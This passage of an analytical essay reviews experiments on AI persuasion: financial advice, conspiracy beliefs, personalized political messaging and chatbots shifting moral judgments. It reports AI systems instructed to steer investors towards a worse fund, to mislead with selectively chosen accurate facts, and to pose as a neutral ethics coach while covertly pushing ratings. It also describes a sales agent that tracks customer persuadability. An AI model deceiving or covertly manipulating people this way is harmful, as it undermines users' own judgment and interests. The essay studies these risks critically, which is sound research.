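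Word counts can't show that conviction caused the extra persuasion, because Claude's messages were also more than twice as long. Researchers could test whether conviction mattered by adding hedges to the same arguments.

### Two funds, one of them better

People may not care much about the answer to a quiz question. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) tested a financial choice in which one option was always better. Each investor first decided how much of a fixed income of 100 units to invest in each of six periods. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same index but had different fees. Fund A charged 2 units on each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units and 3%.

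For somebody who invests 100 units each period, what matters is

- Fund A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.18
- Fund B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.18

The index multiplies both funds' figures by the same amount, so the same fund is better whatever the market does, and no attitude to risk can justify choosing the other. Fund A is better for investments below about 67 units, and Fund B is better above that. For somebody who invests 45 units, the figures are 39.13 for Fund A and 37.83 for Fund B.

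Some investors chose a fund alone, while others first consulted either a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant acting as an adviser. The researchers randomly assigned each chatbot or human adviser one fund to promote. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the investor chose that fund.

| Advice | Investors | Chose the better fund when advised to | Chose the better fund when advised against it |
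|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 600 | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 600 | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Paid lay adviser | 600 | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Paid professional adviser | 200 | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of 300 investors chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when instructed to promote the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when instructed to promote the worse one. When the researchers asked the model to pick the better fund itself, it did so in 99% of 1,000 test cases, so inability doesn't explain its bad advice. Many lay advisers, by contrast, may have sincerely believed in the worse fund. Professional advisers were nearly as persuasive as the chatbot when promoting the worse fund, but the comparison is imprecise because only about 100 investors received advice in each direction.

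Chatbots could mislead even investors who did well alone. Among those for whom Fund B was better, 87.7% chose it without advice, but only about 48% did after either chatbot argued against it. Many may have picked Fund B for its low percentage fee without working out the total cost, so they would have had little to say when a chatbot pointed to the other fee.

Investors with the bank's chatbot were told that another participant, representing the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. This disclosure had no detectable effect, much like the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of investors who chose well was 0.8 percentage points higher than with the neutral chatbot. The standard error implies an interval from about −7 to +9 points, so a modest protective effect remains possible. The disclosure also didn't say which fund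 would earn the bonus, so investors had reason to be suspicious but couldn't tell which recommendation to distrust.

Given the experiment's odds, picking the worse fund cost someone who invested the full 100 units only about 6p on average. People might check advice more carefully before committing their pensions, though real fees are harder to compare.

### Equal power, unequal harm

When Greubel and colleagues' chatbots promoted the better fund, people chose well 88.6% of the time on average, compared with 34.8% when the chatbots promoted the worse one. Suppose two advisers are exactly as persuasive as these chatbots, but one promotes the better fund nine times in ten and the other once in ten. About 83% of the first adviser's clients would choose well, compared with 40% of the second's. A source-matched comparison that measured only persuasive power would show no difference between the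 two advisers.

Greater power also raises the standard that a persuader has to meet. If *q* is the share of cases in which an adviser promotes the better fund, the share of investors choosing well is

- chatbot: 88.6*q* + 34.8(1 − *q*)
- lay adviser: 80.1*q* + 48.8(1 − *q*)

The two are equal when *q* is about 0.62. Investors do better with the chatbot if both promote the better fund more often than that, and with the less persuasive human if both promote it less often. So the fact that an AI is more persuasive than people is a good reason to object to it when its aims are bad or unknown, but a poor reason when it reliably recommends what is best for the client.

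If a persuader wins equally often with true and false answers, its audience's judgement isn't checking it. That didn't quite happen in either experiment. When 70% of people already know the answer, there are more right answers to overturn than wrong ones to correct, so equal changes in accuracy can hide some resistance to falsehood. Claude corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers that people would have given alone, but overturned only 22% of the right ones. The human persuaders corrected 26% and overturned 11%. People resisted falsehood to some extent, but far too little to make a deceptive persuader harmless.

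*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what that ability depends on. In one experiment, students discussed four reasoning questions with GPT-4.5, which was right every time for some students and wrong every time for others. It then argued against a correct answer that the student had given with, on average, 95% confidence. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, the AI won 67% of the time if it had been right before and 21% if it had been wrong. Among those who had seen no answers, it won 38% of the time if it had been right and 48% if it had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

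So the students learned to discount a bad adviser only when someone showed them the answers. Without this feedback, they mainly had their own knowledge to rely on. The first conversations in two earlier experiments were about questions on which the students were very confident. In those conversations, the AI won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions where the students were unsure, Jones and colleagues found that being right gave the AI no such advantage.

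### Substitutes for an answer key

Even if moral questions have right answers, researchers have no agreed set of answers to score people's judgments against. Someone who has become more lenient about favouritism can't look up whether that was an improvement, and can't learn from feedback which advisers to trust. Researchers can use other evidence of whether an influence was good or bad for someone, but each kind can mislead.

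Accuracy of claims is the easiest to measure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against. When told to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only about 4.6 points but still lowered it by about 11. Requiring accuracy can therefore make up for some of the checking that listeners don't do.

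But accurate claims can still mislead. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the model required to be truthful raised belief in the conspiracy by about 5 points, apparently by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Moral arguments have the same problem, as in Breakey's example, where a fact-checker would find nothing to correct in what Anna tells Bob about abortion.

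**Later endorsement** means asking people whether they stand by their new view once they know how they came to hold it. This worked well for conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, after participants learned that the AI had misled them and a second conversation corrected its false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. In a later experiment, honest persuasion kept its effect after corrections. So a full explanation can undo misleading influence without undoing good influence. But the correction is also persuasion, and researchers correcting a moral argument would have to decide what counts as a correction.

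People's opinion of the persuader before they learn the truth is much less useful. Investors were slightly less satisfied with the neutral chatbot when it promoted the worse fund (3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08). In the first conspiracy experiment, however, the AI's arguments got higher ratings from people it had misled than from people it had informed, and the misled group's trust in AI also rose more.

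Regret has the advantage that people sometimes express it without being asked. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, treated remarks such as "I can't believe I listened to what you said" as signs that someone had acted against their own values or judgement. The study detected no cases in which someone had clearly adopted a distorted value judgement. The paper acknowledges that there may still have been some, since people may not notice what happened or return to the chatbot to complain.

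Regret can also come from bad luck. An investor who took excellent advice may regret it after the market falls. Someone who stood up for a colleague on a chatbot's advice may regret it after losing their job, but still think it was right. For value shifts, researchers would have to ask whether people regret holding the new value or only its consequences. Someone whose standards have changed may feel no regret at all, like people brought up in a closed sect.

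## Experiments on personalized persuasion

In the contests with debaters and canvassers, most of the AI's lead came from how much it could say. Critics of AI persuasion have been at least as worried about what it can know about each listener. If an AI tailors its case to each listener in a way no human does, then matching a human persuader is much weaker evidence that its influence is legitimate.

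"Personalization" covers three practices, and the answer differs between them. *Profile targeting* uses facts that the persuader has before the conversation starts, such as a person's age, party or personality. *Tailored rebuttal* answers the reasons a person has just given. *Memory* draws on what the person said or did in earlier conversations. People do all of these too:

| | Canvasser | Friend | Doctor |
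|---|---|---|---|
| Profile targeting | Yes, from the campaign's voter file | Rarely from a file, but knows the facts anyway | Yes, from medical records |
| Tailored rebuttal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memory | Rarely, as most visits happen once | Yes, over years | Often, with the help of notes |

*Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) counts personalized conversations between people among the most effective known ways to reduce prejudice. These conversations are hard to provide widely because they require skilled people. The people who know most about us, such as friends and doctors, usually also have obligations to us, but a canvasser with a voter file does not.

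### Giving both sides the same profile

The best-known experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro et al., 2025), gave GPT-4 and human debaters the same personal data about their opponents. It involved 900 Americans in 600 short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers also chose topics that people tend to feel more or less strongly about, which made 12 conditions of 50 debates each.

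GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences per stage, and the humans wrote more than it did, so its results can't be due to writing more text.

Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. The researchers compared each group with people who had debated a human without a profile:

| Opponent | Saw the profile? | Change in the odds of higher agreement (95% interval) |
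|---|---|---|
| Human | No | Reference group |
| Human | Yes | −15.7% (−42.2% to +23.0%) |
| GPT-4 | No | +21.9% (−16.2% to +77.3%) |
| GPT-4 | Yes | +81.2% (+26.0% to +160.7%) |

The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An increase of 81.2% is an odds ratio of 1.812, and it applies to the odds of ending up above any given step on the scale. It doesn't mean that 81% more people changed their minds, or that anyone moved by 81 points. What it means in practice depends on the starting chance:

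| Chance of ending above a given step, human opponent | Same chance with an odds ratio of 1.812 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 43.7% |
| 50% | 64.4% |
| 90% | 94.2% |

Salvi and colleagues also express the result as a win rate of 64.4%, which is 1.812 / 2.812. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* describes GPT-4 as more persuasive about 64% of the time. But the figure leaves out ties, which are likely to be common on a scale with only five points.

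Salvi and colleagues also ran a simpler regression that gives a rough estimate in points, though they consider it less suitable for this kind of scale. GPT-4 with a profile moved people 0.36 of a step further towards its side than a human without a profile did. The scale spans four steps, so this is about 9 points out of 100, with an interval from 3 to 15. Some of this difference may not be persuasion in the ordinary sense, because people in the other three groups tended to become more attached to the side they had been told to defend. GPT-4 was therefore partly preventing opinions from hardening.

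The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-4 did better because of the profile. The original paper reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with a profile than without one (P = 0.04), but that result came from a calculation error. The *Author Correction* (2026) puts the improvement in the odds at 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07), and says that this comparison alone isn't enough to conclude that personalization helped.

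There is also no evidence that human persuaders gained from the same data. The estimated effect for them is slightly negative, though the interval includes a gain of up to 23% in the odds. They had four minutes to read the profile, decide how to use it and write an opening argument, which is much less time than a campaign has.

The correction retains the claim that GPT-4 used personal information more effectively than people did. With a profile, the odds changed by a factor of 1.49 for GPT-4 and 0.84 for humans, a ratio of about 1.8. The published intervals imply a range of roughly 1.0 to 3.1 for that ratio, so the difference is suggestive but only borderline statistically significant.

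### How much a profile adds

In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 argue against people's views in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on politics in the classroom with 1,819. Some people read a single generic message. Others read a message written by GPT-4 after it was given their religion, income, occupation, party and other details and told not to mention these. Two further groups had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, which had the same details and instruction. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

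The AI mostly moved people by 2.5 to 4 points, and neither the profile nor the conversation clearly improved on the generic message. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have detected differences of more than about 1.5 points. But adding 1.5 points to a 3-point effect would make a message 50% more persuasive, so the experiments could have missed a gain large enough to be useful to a campaign.

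The profile also changed GPT-4's presentation more than its argument. When the researchers had a model summarize the core argument each person received, the summaries overlapped heavily across the groups. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the profile worked differently in their debates, by changing which issues GPT-4 raised. In Reason's example, from a debate on basic income, GPT-4 told a white Republican man about economic growth and the freedom to invest in skills, and told a Black Democratic woman about a safety net and economic justice.

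The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose large British study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also tested several ways of personalizing the AI. One was to add a person's initial rating, and their written explanation of it, to the AI's instructions. Others used demographic and political details as well, either to train the AI or to help a second model choose among its possible replies. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Other changes to the AI mattered much more:

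| Change to the AI | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Personalizing it | 0.43 |
| Telling it to focus on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Having a second model pick the most persuasive reply | 2.32 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

The last two rows concern post-training, which adjusts a model after it has learned to predict text. The 2.32 figure is for open models. For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, picking replies added only 0.63 points. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion, so the gain from personalizing the AI was roughly the size associated with one or two extra claims.

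Targeting can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves employers by 10 points and employees by 6, and another moves employers by 6 and employees by 10. Either argument alone would move an evenly mixed audience by 8 points on average, while giving each group the argument that suits it would move the audience by 10. If one argument works better on both groups, targeting adds nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues take their result as support for theories that people differ little in which arguments persuade them. But the AI may also have been poor at working out which argument suited whom, which would produce the same small gain.

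Smaller studies have had mixed results. In *Tailored Truths* (2025), an AI debater with a profile moved opinions by 0.48 of a step, compared with 0.78 for one without, though the margin of error was nearly 0.48. A mixed strategy did best, at 1.15. Experiments by Lin and colleagues show how easily researchers can overestimate the effect of personalization. Personalization looked like the most effective strategy in an analysis of three experiments, but all three gave everyone personalized answers. A fourth experiment gave some people unpersonalized answers and found no significant difference between the two groups.

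*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) studied a decision on which nobody had a prior view. Its 407 participants read about a flood barrier for a fictional city and then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts' budget. In some conversations, the assistant announced that it would explain things in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive unless it was also warm and complimentary. The plain, neutral assistant was the most persuasive.

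By contrast, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found that an AI was more persuasive when it framed its arguments around a person's demographic details and values. The 240 participants ranked three comparable drug-company stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a preassigned ranking, and ranked them again. For half of them, the AI personalized its framing but kept the recommendation, the evidence and the order of the argument the same. This raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%, and roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the AI's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the AI's manner to the person's personality made no reliable difference.

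A likely reason for the contrast is that a person's values can affect which investment suits them, while their hobbies have no bearing on flood defences. The small average effect in the British study may therefore include larger effects in cases where the right choice depends on who is choosing. Neither of these 2026 experiments included a human adviser, so they don't show whether a human given the same profile would have done as well.

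### Answering the reasons people give

The best evidence for tailored rebuttal comes from conversations about conspiracy theories. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked more than 2,000 people to explain a conspiracy theory they believed, and had an AI respond to the evidence they gave. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. According to Reason, one participant was completely certain that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, citing the collapse of a third building, President Bush's calm reaction and the melting point of steel. The AI answered each point, and her confidence fell to 40%.

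*Just the Facts* compared eight versions of such a conversation among 1,297 people. The effect persisted when the AI gave shorter answers, but it depended on the AI using facts. It also persisted when the researchers told people that the AI wanted to change their minds, asked them to debate it, or had it offer facts without otherwise trying to persuade (and, in some other experiments, when researchers labeled it human). Most participants who felt persuaded credited the AI's reasoning and evidence.

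These results show that the facts are essential, but not that the tailoring is, because an AI that told people its aim or kept its answers short could still respond to what each person had said. A direct test would give each participant a rebuttal that the AI had written for someone else who believed the same theory. For example, someone who doubts the official account of 9/11 because a third building collapsed might read a rebuttal about steel. If participants changed their minds just as much as they did after reading rebuttals written for them, tailoring added little.

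Indirect evidence from comparing conversations with static messages is mixed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message from the same model. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points. Conversation lets an AI answer objections, but it also gives the AI room to make more claims. Argyle and colleagues found no such advantage. They tested two kinds of conversation, and the "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 drew out people's own experiences and offered no new arguments, was often the less effective one. Responding to someone may help mainly when the response contains something they didn't know.

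The 0.43-point estimate measures what the British study's AI gained from extra information about people. It provides little evidence about the value of tailored rebuttal, because even the "unpersonalized" AI heard people's objections during the conversation and could answer them.

Researchers have compared AI and humans fairly on tailored rebuttal, but not on memory. In the contest with elite debaters, both sides could answer their listeners, and restricting the AI's throughput was enough to remove its lead. In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, 838 people talked about immigration with an AI or a paid human persuader, or read a fixed text. The three did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, though people felt the AI addressed their individual concerns better.

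A person's feeling of being understood is weak evidence that a persuader has worked out what they think. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) points out that a persuader can succeed in an open-ended conversation with generic rhetoric, without being sensitive to the other person's state of mind. Many human persuaders presumably succeed this way too.

### Remembering people

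The main difference between a friend and a canvasser is a long shared history, which is also the feature with the least evidence. No published experiment on AI memory or chat history, including those from 2026, appears to have a matched human arm.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) asked 992 people to discuss their relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The AI had a summary of all earlier conversations for one group, a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality for another, and neither for the rest. People came to feel closer to the AI as the days passed, but no faster when it remembered them. *Tailored to you* also describes an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, which similarly found that access to chat history had no effect on social and emotional health, though it made people more likely to see the AI as a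 friend than as a tool.

Personalization didn't make people more willing to take advice. After the first conversation, both personalized groups were less willing to follow it than the group whose AI had no information about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a machine that seems to know them too soon, but this can't fully explain the result, because the memory group's AI had nothing to remember on the first day. They acknowledge that its instructions to personalize may have caused the difference.

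Two other results give more reason for concern. In a task about unusual uses for a household object, people in the memory group accepted more of the AI's plausible suggestions than the unpersonalized group did, though no more of its impossible ones. The number of personal details people revealed also rose faster in the memory group. Both findings are exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests. If the second finding holds up, people tell more to an AI that remembers more about them, which in turn gives it more to remember.

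Five days is a short time to get to know someone. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with one of four AI models, always on the same topic, but it also had no human persuader. A matched experiment lasting days or weeks would be feasible if human advisers kept notes and met the same people each day. It could show whether humans who remember as much as the AI gain as much persuasiveness from it. Researchers can't randomly assign people a friend of ten years, so the comparison between AI and long-term friends, which matters most for values, may always depend on weaker evidence.

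### Objections that don't depend on the size of the effect

There is only weak evidence that personalization breaks the equivalence between AI and human persuaders by making AI more persuasive. The AI's 4.6-point lead over elite debaters is more than ten times the average gain from personalization in the British study. Humans routinely tailor their rebuttals too, and the effect of long memory is unknown. Some objections to personalization would still apply even if it didn't make AI any more persuasive.

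A doctor who used a patient's psychiatric history to canvass for a political party would wrong the patient even if the patient's vote didn't change, because the patient disclosed that history for treatment. Chatbots now collect similarly sensitive information. As Rahman and colleagues describe, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" in June 2026. Someone who reveals their debts to get help with a budget has a complaint if the company uses that information to sell them a loan.

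For personalized persuasion, the parity argument needs a human with the same information and the same permission to use it. An AI that reads someone's private messages isn't comparable to a stranger at their door, even if the two are similarly persuasive. Participants in these experiments supplied their details in surveys, so the measured effects can't reveal a breach of confidence. Argyle and colleagues' instruction not to mention the profile shows how hard a breach could be to notice, because readers can't object to a use of their data that they can't detect in the text. Tailored rebuttal mostly avoids this problem, because a person who states a reason in an argument expects the other side to answer it.

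Exploiting a person's weakness is a different wrong, and it doesn't require private data. One useful test is whether the fact about the person is also a reason for the conclusion. A man's asthma is a reason for him to support clean-air rules, so a campaigner who raises it helps him see what the rules would do for him. An insurance seller who appeals to his loneliness might influence him just as much, but loneliness isn't a reason to buy a policy, even if it makes him more likely to stay in the conversation and agree.

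The same technology can be used to help people or to pressure them. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent for selling insurance that stores summaries of earlier conversations, an estimate of how persuadable each customer persona is, and a record of which price concessions worked. A doctor might use similar notes to remember that a patient fears needles and offer a numbing cream. The sales agent's estimates of persuadability, by contrast, are useful mainly for deciding how much pressure to apply.

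A weakness can also make people easier for an AI to persuade even if the AI doesn't look for it. Exploratory results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that people with less investment expertise were more susceptible to the AI's advice. Participants noticed the personalization and said they had been influenced, but they rated the AI as no more trustworthy or correct. A company could not have told from those ratings that it was steering people.

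The remaining objection is that personalization lets a persuader tell different people incompatible things. The two arguments for basic income are compatible, since the same policy could promote growth and provide a safety net. Giving each listener the argument that matters to them is ordinary good teaching, but it becomes more like what Mills's politician does if the persuader hides what each audience would dislike.

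Suppose a campaign's chatbot tells employers that a reform will hold wages down and tells workers that it will raise them. Each forecast may be vague enough to survive a fact-check, and each listener may think carefully about what they hear. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the conversations, which no listener can do. A politician who said both things in public would face an opponent or a journalist who had heard both.

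Human canvassers can also tell different voters contradictory things. But a campaign that planned this would have to brief many people, any of whom might object or tell a reporter, whereas a chatbot needs only one set of instructions. An experiment that matches an AI and a human conversation by conversation can't detect this difference, because it concerns whether anyone can check all the conversations together.

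Publishing every conversation would allow such checks but expose the private details people had revealed. A campaign could instead publish the chatbot's instructions and a list of the claims it made to each group, with personal details removed, so that outsiders could look for contradictions.

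## Experiments on changes in moral values

Someone who doubts a chatbot's figure for drug prices can look it up, but they have much less to check if it claims that family loyalty excuses a small favour at work. The experiments on policies and factual beliefs suggest that checkable facts accounted for much of the persuasion, and an argument about what people owe each other may contain hardly any. The AI's advantage over humans might therefore shrink when the subject is values, or it might grow because listeners have fewer ways to catch a bad argument.

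### Taking a moral view on someone's word

Moral deference means adopting a moral view because somebody else holds it. Landes and colleagues contrast it with deference about facts. Most of us accept a physicist's word that matter has more than four phases, and nobody faults us for it. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so, even if they are right.

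The usual objection to moral deference is that a good moral view comes with understanding. Someone who sees why eating meat is wrong can explain it and work out whether the same reason applies to leather, while someone who only took a priest's word for it can't. Other critics hold that moral deference is inauthentic, or that it deprives a community of what its members would have contributed by thinking for themselves. If these critics are right, a chatbot could wrong people by shifting their moral values in a way that would be harmless if it shifted their beliefs about physics.

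One reply is that deferring can be the more responsible choice. A judge who knows she goes easy on defendants who remind her of her son may do better to trust a colleague's view of the sentence, since the outcome for the defendant matters more than her own moral growth. People can also defer partially, by treating a friend's opinion as one consideration among several. Cosmos Institute's *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* describes a stronger case for deferring to AI, which might weigh everyone's interests impartially and without getting tired. It notes that Adam Smith, Kant and Rawls also recommended an impartial standpoint, but expected people to imagine it for themselves.

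The reply depends on the adviser being reliable, which is hard to establish without an agreed record of right answers. But the objection to moral deference also applies to human advisers, since someone who takes a priest's word has skipped the same thinking as someone who takes a chatbot's. The objection therefore casts doubt on the parity argument's second premise, that the human's influence would have been legitimate. It gives a reason to judge the AI and the human differently only if people defer more to one of them.

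### Five minutes with a persuasive chatbot

Teng and colleagues recruited young adults (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong. Besides the manager who promotes a relative, their eight scenarios included a judge who takes a friend's case, a teacher who hits a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, and a father who insists that his son become a pilot. People in a pilot study had rated all eight near the middle of the scale, so opinions had room to move either way.

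Participants spoke to the chatbot for five minutes about each scenario, and it replied in text. Its instructions described it as a neutral ethics coach and prohibited it from revealing which way it was trying to move the participant's rating. To lower a rating, it brought up the person's motives, the pressure they were under and whether the harm could be undone. To raise one, it brought up lasting harm and the duties of the person's role. The control chats covered topics such as whether cats are better than dogs.

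The arguments for strictness had a larger effect than the arguments for leniency, which shifted ratings by half a point. Among the 26 people with data for the strictness direction, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 straight after the chat and was 4.67 two weeks later. But the arguments for leniency didn't significantly reduce the punishment people wanted, and the arguments for strictness increased it only at the two-week follow-up.

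Teng and colleagues say that the effects strengthened over the two weeks. Neither direction changed significantly between the end of the chat and the follow-up, however, and ratings after the neutral chats also drifted down:

| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats arguing for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral chats | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| **Extra change from arguing for leniency** | | **−0.47** | **−0.47** |

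Another problem is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the middle when people answer again. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so this tendency is easy to confuse with persuasion. Teng and colleagues checked for it by looking only at neutral-chat scenarios whose ratings had started above the midpoint. Those ratings didn't change during the session, so the immediate effect is probably real. Over the next two weeks they fell significantly, while the persuaded ratings stayed where they were. The researchers take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between persuaded and comparable unpersuaded ratings also narrowed, so some of the shift that remained at two weeks would probably have happened anyway.

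It is also unclear whether participants noticed the steering, because nobody asked them. Teng and colleagues infer that they didn't, because they found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. But participants could have noticed the steering and still liked the persuasive chatbot.

Teng and colleagues suggest that AI influence may outlast human influence because chatbots tailor arguments more precisely than people can. Their experiment had no human persuader, so it can't test whether AI influence lasts longer or whether chatbots tailor arguments more precisely. Adding a human who followed the same script would have given little support for parity anyway, because clients could also justifiably complain about a human counsellor who secretly steered them while claiming to be neutral.

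### From single verdicts to a moral outlook

Lyu and colleagues came closer to measuring values. They built one chatbot that argued for following moral rules and another that argued for maximizing overall well-being, and 124 people each discussed 20 dilemmas with one of them. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act produces the better outcome, so the two principles conflict. In the other ten, the harm isn't worth it on either principle. Let *I* be the share of conflicting dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm, and *C* the share of the others. The standard formulas are

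U = *C* − *I*

D = *I* / (1 − U)

where U is the inclination to maximize well-being and D the inclination to follow rules. Someone who rejects the harm in 6 of the 10 conflicting dilemmas and 9 of the 10 others has a U of 0.3 and a D of about 0.86.

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination it argued for and left the other one unchanged. Both effects were still there two weeks later, though the increase in rule-following had partly faded. But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed, so they may have remembered the verdicts without changing their general outlook.

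A second experiment, with 274 Americans, offers some evidence that the change affects people's views on policies the chatbots never mentioned. Participants rated 11 such policies, including mandatory vaccination and government surveillance. The rule-following chatbot strengthened people's inclination to follow rules, and this stronger inclination was associated with less support for ten of the policies. The researchers randomized the chatbots but not the inclinations, so something else could explain the link between inclination and support. They found no such indirect effect for the other chatbot.

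### The same moral advice under two labels

In one of several label-swap experiments on moral advice, Landes and colleagues gave 189 British adults six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice written by GPT-4o. They attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". People who read selfish advice answered about 13 points more selfishly, on a 100-point scale, than people who read altruistic advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, but the label did not significantly change how far the advice moved them. According to the published statistics, the advice's effect differed between the labels by about 2 points, with a margin of error of nearly 11, so the experiment could have failed to detect a label that removed most of the effect.

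Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 Americans whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Everyone first read advice that an early version of ChatGPT had written, attributed either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor". Some people saw only the recommendation, and others also saw reasons for it.

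| Stated adviser | Reasons given? | Would push if advised to | Would push if advised not to | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Krügel and colleagues report no significant difference between the advisers, but they tested the two directions of advice separately. The gap between the directions better measures how much the advice mattered. It averages 58 percentage points for the moral adviser and about 48 for ChatGPT, and by a rough calculation that difference is at the edge of statistical significance. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the gap was 55 points for a moral adviser and 38 for ChatGPT. Together, the two experiments suggest that the AI label made advice on this dilemma modestly less influential, though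 ChatGPT still influenced people a great deal.

Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found that advice had almost the same effect on a sample of mostly German students whether it was attributed to "ChatGPT" or to a "moral expert". Advice to follow a moral rule raised the odds of choosing the rule-following option by 75% with the ChatGPT label (interval 38% to 122%) and by 78% with the expert label (40% to 127%). Advice to choose the best overall outcome had no detectable effect under either label. These averages include two dilemmas with no real moral content, such as whether to take a train or a bus. In another of Wolff's studies, people saw advice from an AI and a human side by side. When the two disagreed, people showed no general preference for either and tended to follow the advice they found more helpful.

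Two other studies fit this pattern. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human advisers more but still moved their judgements towards an AI's advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, the median judgement moved one step on a five-point scale towards the recommended option, whether the adviser was a human or a robot. L seems to be zero or modestly negative for moral advice, as for policy messages.

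### Whether people weigh the reasons

Equal shifts don't show whether people thought about the arguments or just deferred. Landes and colleagues investigated this in two further experiments, though only with AI advisers. In the first, 490 people tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which gave some of them sensible advice and others nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to fix a group project. People rated the nonsensical version far lower, but when both versions later gave the same sensible moral advice, the two were equally persuasive.

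In the second experiment, AdviceAI recommended selling the promised laptop online for the higher price. Each of the 663 participants read the recommendation with either good reasons, only a restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, including that laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated. The recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards selling online, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice that seems good enough, without weighing it properly.

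That conclusion is plausible but stronger than the data support. The published averages imply that good reasons moved people by nearly 10 points. A rough interval for the extra 3 points runs from −1 to +7, so good reasons may have added nothing or may have doubled the effect. People can also supply obvious reasons themselves, such as the appeal of an extra $100, so a bare recommendation might prompt them to think again rather than replace their own thinking.

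Krügel and colleagues' results are more useful for comparing sources, because reasons made no significant difference for either adviser. If people are deferring, they seem to defer to a human in much the same way. But Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, found that reasons did matter. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups. A control group judged dilemmas without outside influence. The other three first heard mostly unconventional answers from an AI voice that gave reasons, an AI voice that gave none, or six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. The AI voice had much more influence when it gave a sentence or two of justification, nearly as much as the six actors. The comparison with the actors isn't matched, since they outnumbered the AI and gave no reasons.

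### A direct test on values

None of these experiments pairs an AI with a human who makes the same moral case, then checks later whether people endorse the change. One that did could use letters, because an overnight reply hides how fast the writer types:

1. Participants judge a set of moral cases and explain their view on one issue, such as favouring relatives at work. They also say which kinds of influence they would accept.
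2. A coin toss decides which side the adviser will argue. This keeps regression to the mean from looking like persuasion.
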